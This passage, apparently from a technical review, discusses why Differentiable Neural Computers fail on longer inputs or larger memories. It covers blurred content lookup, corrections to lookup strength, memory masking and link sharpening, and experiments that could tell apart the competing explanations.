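| 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 7.3 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The damage depends heavily on the strength the controller learned. At a strength of 10, the extra slots reduce the weight on the correct slot by only about two percentage points. Training with more slots should encourage higher strengths, since a weight of 0.75 on the correct slot requires a strength of 5.0 with 50 slots and 6.6 with 256. This may be one reason the traversal network performed well when the memory size changed.

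Partial matches require a larger increase in strength. If the other slots have similarity $s$ instead of 0, the right slot's similarity exceeds theirs by only $1-s$, so the added strength has to be $\ln(499/49)/(1-s)$. At $s = 0.5$, that is 4.6 instead of 2.3. Similarities vary in real memories, so no single correction is exactly right for every lookup.

The effect on the data also depends on how full the memory is. Suppose the list has 15 elements, the unused slots contain only zeros, and the strength is 5. With 50 slots, a lookup returns 0.75 of the right vector and a total of 0.07 from the other 14 elements. With 500 slots, these figures fall to 0.23 and 0.02. The ratio of right to wrong data is unchanged, but the controller receives a vector less than a third as large as in training. If a list of 500 elements fills the memory, the same lookup returns 0.23 of the right vector and 0.77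 from the wrong ones. Memory extension can therefore cause errors on short lists, because the returned vector shrinks, and on long lists, because most of the returned data can come from the wrong elements.

Writing suffers too, because the write head can use content lookup to find an item it needs to update. With a weight of 0.23, even a full erase leaves 77% of the old content in the slot.

### From 50 slots to 500

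Ofner and Kern enlarged the memory of their trained networks from 50 slots to 500. The table shows the longest input each network could handle by the 95% measure, for the ordinary LSTM controller and for the one with both state compression and state regularisation.

| Task | LSTM | LSTM with both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 10 | 150 |
| Differentiation | 20 | 250 |
| Addition | 60 | 400 |
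| Search | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the memory from 50 slots to 500 reduced the number of elements the ordinary LSTM could copy from 17 to 10. The new limit is within the training range of 5 to 15, so long inputs can't be the cause. The constrained network improved from 39 elements to 150, ten times the training maximum. It still failed long before it ran out of slots. Ofner and Kern attribute such failures to noise that accumulates as the network runs.

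On the search task, the two networks handled 18 and 17 elements with 50 memory slots, but neither passed at any length with 500. Constraining the controller therefore doesn't make memory extension safe for every task.

Sorting is harder to judge. By the 95% measure, the constrained network fell from 48 elements to 15, but its accuracy stayed near 90% almost up to length 500. A small loss of accuracy at every length was enough to push it below the threshold.

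A steady 90% is less impressive than it sounds, however. By the same rough calculation as before, a network that ignored its input and gave each numeral an equal share of its answer would get about 80% of the symbols right at length 50, 90% at length 200 and 94% at length 500. The extended network did better than this on shorter lists but no better on the longest ones. Whole-sequence accuracy, or a test with many more numerals, would show how much the network was still sorting.

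The revised 2025 abstract reports that enlarging the memory allowed Ofner and Kern's DNC to process inputs 10.4 times as long. This matches the result on differentiation, where the constrained network with 500 slots reached 250 elements and the ordinary LSTM with 50 slots reached 24, so the ratio combines the effect of the constraints with the effect of ten times as much memory. The constrained network's inputs were 12.5 times as long as those the ordinary LSTM handled with 500 slots, and about 16.7 times the training maximum of 15. On copying, the constrained network with 500 slots handled inputs 8.8 times as long as the ordinary LSTM with 50.

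It isn't obvious why constraining the controller should help at all, since the constraints don't change the softmax. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The constrained controllers may have learned higher lookup strengths, which would protect them from the extra slots.
- They may rely more on links, which don't blur when the memory grows.
- Both kinds of controller may receive equally weak vectors, but an ordinary LSTM may let them push its cell state further and further from familiar values.

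The first two could be checked by recording the strengths and the balance between lookup and links in the trained networks. A simple test of the third would be to correct the strengths in the ordinary LSTM's memory. If the LSTM then copied as far as the constrained network, blurred lookup would account for most of the gap. If it still failed, the controller would be the more likely problem.

### Correcting the strength

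Shamshoum and colleagues identified blurred lookup as the cause of the decline and tested a correction. They used their shortest-path DNC with one planning step per edge, trained with 200 memory slots. Without extra slots, its accuracy dropped at around 200 edges, as expected if it stored each edge in a separate slot. With 1,000 slots and no correction, its accuracy was near zero at every graph size, including those in the training range.

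The correction divides every lookup strength by a constant $\tau$:

$$\text{weights} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}\,D(k, M[i])\right)$$

With $\tau = 0.65$, the network worked on much larger graphs than before. Setting $\tau = 0.85$ worked well for a memory twice the original size. Nothing else in the network changed, so the result is strong evidence that blurred lookup caused most of the failure. It also shows that training with a fairly large memory doesn't guarantee strengths high enough for a larger one.

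For a given increase in memory size, dividing the strength and adding to it give the same result at only one strength. Going from 200 slots to 1,000 requires adding $\ln(999/199)$, or 1.6, to the strength in the simple case of one exact match and no partial ones. Dividing by 0.65 adds 1.6 only if the original strength is about 3. It raises a strength of 1 to 1.5 when 2.6 is needed, and a strength of 10 to 15.4 when 11.6 would be enough. For the doubled memory, the two corrections agree at a strength of about 3.9. If most of the network's strengths were around 3 or 4, this would explain why a constant divisor worked so well, and the additive correction might then do better on networks whose strengths vary widely.

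The additive correction also provides a value without a search. Shamshoum and colleagues found $\tau$ by trying different values, which requires examples with known answers for the enlarged memory. Such examples are easy to generate for shortest paths, but someone who enlarges the memory because long examples are scarce may not have them.

Shamshoum and colleagues cite Ofner and Kern as having shown that performance decays with an extended memory, especially on more complex tasks. This is accurate for the ordinary LSTM controller, and for search with either type of controller. But the constrained controllers largely avoided the decay on copying, differentiation and addition without any correction to the lookup. Constraining the controller and correcting the lookup affect different parts of the network and could be combined. Search is the natural task for testing the combination, because it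 worked with 50 slots and the constraints alone didn't prevent the decay with a larger memory.

### A memory that grows with the input

The corrected network with 1,000 slots did worse on small graphs than the original with 200. Shamshoum and colleagues attribute this to the amount of irrelevant memory. When the graph and the memory are both five times as large, the proportion of unused slots is the same as in training, so the corrected strength is appropriate. A small graph leaves nearly all the slots unused, which never happened in training.

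They solve this by enlarging the memory only when an input needs it. The network starts with its original memory and $\tau = 1$. Whenever it has used more than 65% of the slots, the memory doubles and $\tau$ is multiplied by 0.85. For a network trained with 200 slots, the sizes are as follows.

| Slots in use | Memory size | Strength divided by |
|---|---|---|
| up to 130 | 200 | 1 |
| 131–260 | 400 | 0.85 |
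| 261–520 | 800 | 0.72 |
| 521–1,040 | 1,600 | 0.61 |

After each doubling, about a third of the memory is in use. This is close to the highest usage in training, which was 37.5% if each of the 75 edges took one of the 200 slots. The growing memory kept the original accuracy on small graphs and still worked on large ones. It also saves computation, since small inputs don't use the large link matrix.

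The rule resembles the 2016 proposal for an unbounded memory, but it has the advantages of adding slots well before the memory is full and adjusting the strength each time. The repeated factor of 0.85 starts to overshoot after several doublings. At 1,600 slots, it turns a strength of 4 into 6.5, whereas the additive correction gives 6.1. The difference is unlikely to matter much here, but it would matter more in a very large memory.

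Sparse access memory also avoids most of the problem, because each read divides its weight among only a few slots, regardless of the memory's size.

### Other sources of error in the memory

Correcting the strength, even perfectly, does not help if the wrong slot matches the key or the links lead to a blurred mixture of slots. In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) identified three such faults in the DNC and proposed a change for each.

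**Masked lookup.** A network often has to find a slot from only part of its contents. For example, it might mark the start of a list with a tag in the slot's first number and store data in the rest. Suppose the right slot contains (1, 2, 2, 1) and the key is (1, 0, 0, 0). Cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole stored vector, so the data lower the score to 0.32. With a key strength of 5 and 50 other slots at similarity 0, the right slot gets a weight of only 0.09.

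Csordás and Schmidhuber have the controller produce a mask $m$, which multiplies both the key and the stored vectors before the comparison:

$$C(M,k,\beta,m)[i] = \mathrm{softmax}_i\{\beta\, D(k \odot m,\; M[i] \odot m)\}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. A mask of (1, 0, 0, 0) would raise the similarity to 1 and the weight to 0.75, but the researchers kept every mask value above 0.1 because masks that could reach zero slowed training. A mask of (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) works nearly as well, giving a similarity of 0.96 and a weight of 0.71.

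The mask can change from one lookup to the next. In one task, each stored item had two halves, and the network had to find the second half from the first and later do the reverse. The mask switched halves when the type of query changed. Masking also sped up training on associative recall, with 12 runs of each network.

When a DNC frees a slot, it lowers the slot's usage figure but does not erase the data, so content lookup can still find it. If the network marks the start of every list the same way, then frees one list and stores another, a search for the mark matches both starting slots equally well and returns a blend of their contents.

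The remedy uses a retention figure that the DNC already calculates. For slot $i$, it is $\psi_t[i] = \prod_r (1 - f^r_t\, w^r_{t-1}[i])$, where $f^r_t$ is the free gate of read head $r$ and $w^r_{t-1}[i]$ is the head's previous weight on the slot. If a gate is 1 and its head read only that slot, the retention is 0. Csordás and Schmidhuber multiply the slot's contents by this figure as well as its usage:

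$$M_t[i] = \psi_t[i]\, M_{t-1}[i]\,(1 - w^w_t[i]\, e_t) + w^w_t[i]\, v_t$$

Partial erasure may not be enough, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's size. A slot whose contents are scaled down to 1% of their original values still points in the same direction and can match the key as well as before. Erasure works because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator of the similarity, which brings the score close to zero once the remaining values are small enough. The free gates therefore have to be very close to 1.

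Erasing old data could matter more after the memory is enlarged. In a small memory, new data soon overwrite the old, but a larger memory may have enough unused slots for old data to survive much longer. A network that had no trouble with old data in training could then start to retrieve them by mistake.

**Sharper links.** Each write that spreads over several slots adds some noise to the link matrix, and following one link after another compounds it. Csordás and Schmidhuber raise the weights $d$ produced by the links to a power $s$ and rescale them, much as the NTM does after each shift:

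$$S(d,s)[i] = \frac{d[i]^s}{\sum_j d[j]^s}$$

With $s = 3$, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.974, 0.023 and 0.003. The controller sets $s$ at each step. Sharpening doesn't repair the link matrix, so it can also strengthen a mistake. If noise has given the wrong slot a weight of 0.55 and the right one 0.45, sharpening with $s = 3$ raises the wrong slot's weight to 0.65.

### What the three changes achieved

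The clearest results come from a long version of repeat copy. With only 16 memory slots, the network has to store and output between 2 and 14 sequences in turn, each up to 8 vectors long. The ordinary DNC failed, and its output became especially blurred after about 50 steps. With real erasure and sharper links, the network solved the task without error. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that a DNC solves shorter versions by learning a different key for each sequence, which would fail when there are more sequences than keys. They couldn't confirm this because the keys are hard to interpret.

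They could, however, see how the network moved through its memory. Without sharpening, it hardly used the links and relied on content lookup, probably with a learned counter as the key. With sharpening, it followed the links in every sequence. The two hand-made copiers described at the beginning differ in the same way, since one counts and the other moves to the slot written next. Sharper links may therefore both reduce errors and make the procedure that works at any length easier to learn. They should also make extending the memory safer, because following links doesn't depend on the number of slots.

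Sharpening doesn't help on every task. It slowed learning on associative recall and didn't improve results on the 20 bAbI question-answering tasks.

| Network | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DNC | 16.9% |
| Masking and erasure | 9.5% |
| Masking and sharpening | 10.5% |
| All three changes | 11.0% |
| Erasure and sharpening | 15.3% |

Masking accounts for most of the improvement, since removing it from the full set of changes loses almost three quarters of the gain. Erasure made no clear difference. The network with all three changes did slightly worse than the one without erasure, but the gap is well within the variation between runs. Sharper links didn't help, probably because answering these questions rarely requires reading words in the order they arrived.

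Csordás and Schmidhuber report no tests with inputs longer than those in training, or with added memory slots. Their results show that the changes remove faults and make some tasks learnable, but the benefit for enlarging the memory is still an inference from how the memory works.

### What to try first

The cheapest steps leave the trained weights alone, so they should come before any that require retraining.

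1. Run the trained network with the larger memory on inputs from the training range. If accuracy falls there, the extra slots are to blame, and tests on longer inputs can wait.
2. Correct the lookup strength. The additive formula gives a starting value, and a search over $\tau$ can refine it if longer examples are available.
3. Let the memory grow with the input, so that short inputs keep the memory size the network was trained with.
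4. If long inputs still fail, record how often the network uses lookup and how often it follows links. Blurred links call for sharpening, while lookups that find the wrong slot call for masking or real erasure. Masking and learned sharpening need new controller outputs and therefore retraining. Erasure needs no new weights, but a network trained without it may have learned to reread slots after freeing them, so retraining is safer there too.
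5. When retraining, constrain the controller as well, at least for tasks like copying and addition. If lookups are still too weak, train with more slots or use sparse access, and accept the extra cost or the change of design.

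## Judging whether the network has learned an algorithm

A DNC that can sort 48 numerals after training on lists of 5 to 15 has learned something that carries over to longer lists, but the score doesn't show what. There are three possibilities, and each needs different evidence. The network may just be robust enough to work somewhat beyond its training range. It may follow a rule that would work at any length, given enough memory. Or it may carry out an algorithm that a person could recognise and write down.

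### The evidence for each claim

Test scores are enough to establish robustness. If a network makes no mistakes on 640 random inputs of one length, the number Ofner and Kern used, its true error rate at that length is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to that length and to inputs drawn the same way. A network whose internal values drift slowly may do well at twice the training length and fail at four times that length.

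Test scores alone cannot show that a network has learned a rule that works at every length, because it can be right on every tested input and wrong on the next longer one. Researchers also need a reason to think that longer inputs give the controller nothing new to handle. Robinson's bracket-checking network, which used 76 internal states at every length tested, provides this kind of evidence. A network whose accuracy stays flat until it runs out of memory slots provides similar evidence if adding slots raises that limit. The accuracy plateau that Shamshoum and colleagues found is weaker evidence, because it came from adding planning steps on the same inputs.

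To show that a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers have to describe the algorithm's steps, change something partway through a run and predict the result. Suppose a DNC trained to sort has just read the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 0, and researchers replace the stored vector for 3 with a copy of the one for 1. If the network sorts by looking up the smallest stored numeral, it should now output 0, 1, 1, 1, 4, but if it sorts with counters in its cell state, it should still output 0, 1, 1, 3, 4.

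Small recurrent networks without external memory allow a more complete test. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* used networks that move among a finite set of learned states, partly so that researchers could extract an automaton, a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The correct table for checking whether a string contains an even number of ones has two states and four entries, so a person can verify it for strings of every length. A DNC is harder to reduce to a table because its next action also depends on what it reads from memory.

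A recognisable algorithm may not work at every length. The hand-made copier that labels each number with its position follows a clear procedure, but a trained version may fail at the first label it did not see in training. Conversely, a network could follow a rule that works at every length but that nobody can describe in ordinary terms.

### Paths through the controller's states

Ofner and Kern ran their trained controllers on inputs of 30 elements, twice the training maximum, and plotted the path of the cell state from step to step. In most trials that transferred poorly, the path drifted steadily in one direction, while in most that transferred well, it looped back through clusters of states, often with one cluster for each numeral.

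A rule that works at any length should produce loops in the controller's states, because a controller with a fixed number of states must eventually return to an earlier one. With 20 states, for example, it must repeat one within 21 steps. Clusters for individual numerals are also consistent with such a rule, because they suggest that the state depends mainly on the current numeral and very little on how many came before it.

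There were exceptions. Some networks with loops on the search task still failed on longer inputs, while others sorted long lists well without clear loops. Ofner and Kern concluded that loops are neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

Search is an exception because its answers depend on position. If the controller's state loops, the record of position has to be in the memory matrix, but the loops don't show whether the network stored it there or can rescale it correctly.

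It is surprising that a network can sort when its cell state doesn't follow a loop, but the state can drift without doing harm. If the weights that read the state have no component in the direction of the drift, the network behaves the same at step 200 as at step 20. A plot of the states would show the drift, but not that it has no effect on the network's behaviour.

State regularisation may also confound the link between loops and transfer. It rewards the network for bringing cell states together, so it could produce loops and improve transfer through separate mechanisms. Comparing trials that used the same controller would reduce this problem, but there are only ten trials per controller.

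The plots use t-SNE, which places points from a high-dimensional space on a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together. It doesn't preserve larger distances well, so the gap between two clusters may mean little. t-SNE can also break a continuous path into pieces.

A plot at length 30 can also miss a slow drift. Suppose the clusters lie 4 units apart and the state drifts by 0.02 units per step. Sorting 30 numerals takes about 60 steps, so the drift adds up to 1.2 units and the clusters still look separate. Over the 200 steps needed for 100 numerals, it adds up to 4 units, the full distance between two clusters.

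In their 2025 revision, Ofner and Kern also report that the paths of better solutions often curved more sharply. Curvature quantifies the difference between drifting and looping, and researchers can calculate it from the full cell states instead of a two-dimensional plot. But a path can curve without returning to its starting point, as a spiral staircase does.

One simple measure of curvature is the angle between successive steps of the network's state. This angle is 0 degrees for a straight drift and 90 degrees at each corner of a square loop. It averages about 120 degrees for a high-dimensional state that jumps randomly around a fixed point. High curvature therefore rules out a straight drift but doesn't establish a loop, because noise can also produce it.

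A more direct measure would be the distance from each state on a long input to the nearest state that occurred in training. If this distance stays small at lengths 30, 60 and 100, the controller is staying close to states it visited in training, whatever the shape of its path. Measuring this distance in a DNC would also test the unexplored states hypothesis.

### How the sorting networks used their memory

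Ofner and Kern also compiled histograms of how the networks used their memory. On sorting, the networks that transferred well stored the numerals in the order they arrived and looked them up by content while answering. They apparently sorted the numerals only as they retrieved them.

This is much like the procedure in which a network repeatedly looks up the smallest numeral still in memory. It is further evidence that these networks sorted with their memory instead of with counters, as the lengths at which they failed had already suggested.

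The histograms also help explain why extending the memory lowered the constrained network's limit on sorting but raised it on copying. Extra slots weaken the lookups that sorting relied on, while a network can copy by following links from start to finish. This explanation would be stronger with evidence that the copying networks use links.

A histogram records which slots a network reads, but the controller may ignore some of what it receives. Replacing a stored numeral, as in the example above, would test whether the answer depends on it. Researchers could also swap the contents of two slots after the network has read the list. The sorted answer shouldn't change if the network finds numerals by content, but it might change if the network also relies on the order of the slots.

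### When short examples do fix a rule

He and Wu give conditions under which short examples are enough. The controller must have a finite number of states, and at each step it may receive only the current symbol and records from a finite set, found by exact matching. For any task, there is then some length such that every such controller that answers correctly up to that length is correct on every input its memory can hold.

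The proof is a counting argument. A finite number of situations allows only a finite number of rules. Each wrong rule has a shortest input on which it fails, so testing every input up to the length of the longest of these excludes all the wrong rules.

It may take very long test inputs to establish that a network has learned an algorithm, because a controller with many spare states can use them to count and change its behaviour once the count passes the training range. Far shorter inputs are enough if the controller also makes the same moves and writes as the correct procedure, because it then only has to meet every situation once. He and Wu calculate that inputs up to length 2 cover every situation for reversing a string of bits, and inputs up to length 9 do so for adding binary numbers.

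One design uses a memory made of cycles, called clocks. Suppose a clock has four readings, 0 to 3, and the network has to reverse a, b, c. It stores a at reading 1, b at 2 and c at 3. To answer, it retrieves the latest symbol stored at the current reading, which is c, and outputs it. It then moves the clock back one reading to output b, and back one more to output a. The controller moves the clock but never receives its reading, so it can't tie its behaviour to a particular position.

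The clock's cycle also limits the input length the network can handle. With five symbols, a to e, the clock returns to reading 1 for the fifth. The network correctly outputs e, d, c and b, but when it looks for a at reading 1, it finds e instead, because e is the latest symbol there. He and Wu prove that the machine behaves as it would with unlimited clocks as long as it always looks back less than a full cycle.

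Combining cycles extends this range cheaply. Cycles of 3 and 4 readings that advance together return to the same combination only after 12 steps. Cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 readings distinguish 2,310 moments with only 28 units. If the combined cycle has length $L$, the theory predicts that accuracy on reversing $n$ random bits, for $n > L$, will be

$$\frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n-L)}{n}$$

because the first $L$ answers are right and the rest are right half the time. For $L = 60$ and $n = 100$, this gives 80%. The measured accuracies were within 0.27 percentage points of the predicted curve on average. Predicting how a network will fail is much stronger evidence about its procedure than observing that it succeeds.

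The experiments trained a recurrent controller with three clocks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it at lengths 41 to 500 on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues. Of the 30 runs that learned the training lengths, 27 averaged at least 99% accuracy on the longer strings. Of the 19 LSTM runs that learned the training lengths, 12 reached that level, all on tasks that need no growing memory. None of the 19 Transformer runs that learned the training lengths did. Replacing the clocks with larger ones, without retraining, let controllers trained on at most five symbols reverse strings of a million symbols without error.

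For these results, He and Wu built a memory to fit the theory and trained only the controller. The results show that a controller can learn a length-independent procedure from short examples when the memory suits it, but not that a DNC would learn to use its slots and links in this way.

In He and Wu's machine, the memory readings cycle and the controller needs only a finite set of states, whereas the loops in Ofner and Kern's plots are in the DNC's controller. A looping controller satisfies one of the theory's conditions, but a DNC's soft lookup still violates another, exact matching.

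He and Wu tested that condition by keeping the lookup blurred after training. Every run still learned the training lengths, but accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48% and 71% on tasks that depend on earlier symbols. Modular arithmetic, which needs no clock, remained exact. Because the wiring was the same in both versions, this is direct evidence that blurred lookup can prevent transfer to longer sequences even when training looks perfect.

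Another experiment gave the controller the current step number, then shifted that number on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols to see whether the answers changed. On reversal, duplication and a task with a stack, at most 0.05% of answers changed, and the networks were exact at length 500. On modular arithmetic, 33% to 55% of answers changed when the step numbers matched those of much longer inputs, and accuracy at length 500 was only 29% to 67%. These results support the idea that a DNC's cell state could drift harmlessly if the network doesn't use the part that drifts.

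Networks trained on short inputs learned rules that were almost right. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, they fitted the training sums but made errors on longer ones, more often in the higher bits. Training on sums of up to twenty symbols nearly eliminated these errors. Ofner and Kern's training range of 5 to 15 elements could cause similar errors on longer inputs, especially for formulas, because short formulas contain little nesting.

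### Five explanations compared

The literature offers five main explanations for poor transfer: the controller's state drifts, the memory has the wrong form, the network has too few steps, lookups are blurred, or training reveals too little of the procedure. The table compares their predictions with Ofner and Kern's 2021 results. Changes "with constraints" result from replacing the ordinary LSTM controller with the one that has both constraints, using 50 slots. Changes "with more slots" result from increasing the constrained controller's slots from 50 to 500. Each number is the longest input on which the median trial scored above 95%.

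| Explanation | Sort | Search | Formula evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting states | Constraints should help, and do (23 to 48) | Constraints should help, but don't (18 to 17) | Constraints should help, but don't (32 to 29) |
| Wrong kind of memory | A DNC should be able to transfer, and does with a suitable controller | No clear prediction | Deep nesting should cause failure with any controller; consistent so far |
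| Too few steps | The network has enough steps, so time shouldn't be the limit; consistent | Rescaling the positions may need more steps; untested | Retrieving operations may need more steps; untested |
| Blurred lookup | More slots should hurt, and do (48 to 15) | More slots should hurt, and do (17 to 0) | Depends on whether the network uses lookup or links |
| Too little supervision | Answers alone should not be enough, but they are, up to about the number of slots | Feedback on each step should help; untested in this DNC | Feedback on each step should help; untested in this DNC |

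Drift is the best explanation for the gap between controllers on sorting, because the controllers had the same kind of memory, the same number of steps and the same training examples. The main alternative is that the ordinary LSTM holds part of the data in its cell state. Drift doesn't explain the results on the other two tasks, where constraining the controller didn't help.

Blurred lookup is best supported as an explanation for the losses after memory extension, where only the number of slots changed. Csordás and Schmidhuber also found noisy, flat lookups when they examined a DNC's internal activity. But blurring alone can't explain the original sorting results, because the ordinary and constrained controllers both worked with 50 slots, and one failed at less than half the length of the other. The constraints could have led the network to learn sharper lookups, which would make both explanations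 partly right.

The form of the memory matters most for formulas, because a DNC has no stack. He and Wu's results suggest that adding a stack may not be enough. Their machine could in principle use its clocks to evaluate bracketed arithmetic, but no run learned the task, even at the training lengths. Delétang and colleagues' Stack-RNN did better with a much simpler controller, so the controller and the training procedure probably matter too.

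He and Wu's machine needed $k-1$ clocks to sort $k$ kinds of symbol, because it has to track where each kind after the first begins in the output. With fewer clocks, no run learned even the training lengths. A DNC doesn't have this limit because it can look up the smallest remaining item by content, whereas He and Wu's machine finds records only by their clock readings. This difference explains the apparent conflict between their sorting results and those on the DNC.

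They also wrote a multiplier by hand that was exact up to length 100 with about $n^2/2$ extra steps, but scored at most 52%, close to chance, without them. This shows that a perfect controller and a suitable memory can't compensate for missing steps. It doesn't imply that networks had too few steps on Ofner and Kern's tasks, because multiplying needs far more work than sorting with a lookup.

The best support for supervision as an explanation comes from Tanneberg and colleagues. Their network, which received feedback on every operation, was more reliable on search and arithmetic expressions than on sorting, roughly the reverse of the DNC's pattern. However, their tasks and architecture also differed, so the feedback may not have caused the reversal.

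### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would change one part of a trained DNC and leave the others alone. The cell-state swap described earlier does this for the controller, and two other tests also need no retraining:

- **Make the lookup exact.** At each read by content, take only the slot with the largest weight. If search then works on longer lists or with 500 slots, blurring was the problem. A network that had learned to use blended reads could get worse, so the first check should be on short lists.
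- **Separate length from depth.** A balanced formula of 29 symbols is nearly twice as long as any in training but needs to nest only three levels deep, which is within the training range. A lopsided formula of 17 symbols is barely longer than the training maximum and nests four levels deep. Failure on the lopsided formula alone would point to the memory, and failure on the balanced one alone would point to drift or accumulated errors.

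The remaining questions require new training runs. For search, the network could give a yes-or-no answer for each element instead of reporting positions as fractions. It would still have to identify the same matches, but would no longer have to produce a number that depends on the length of the list. If the constrained controller then transferred, the main obstacle would have been the form of the answer.

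For formulas, researchers could train one DNC with pauses of random length after closing brackets, and another that has to output the value of each bracket as it closes. This would test separately whether the network needs more time to compute or needs training on intermediate results. If neither change helped with deeper nesting, but replacing the DNC's memory with a stack did, the form of the memory would be the most likely cause of the failure.
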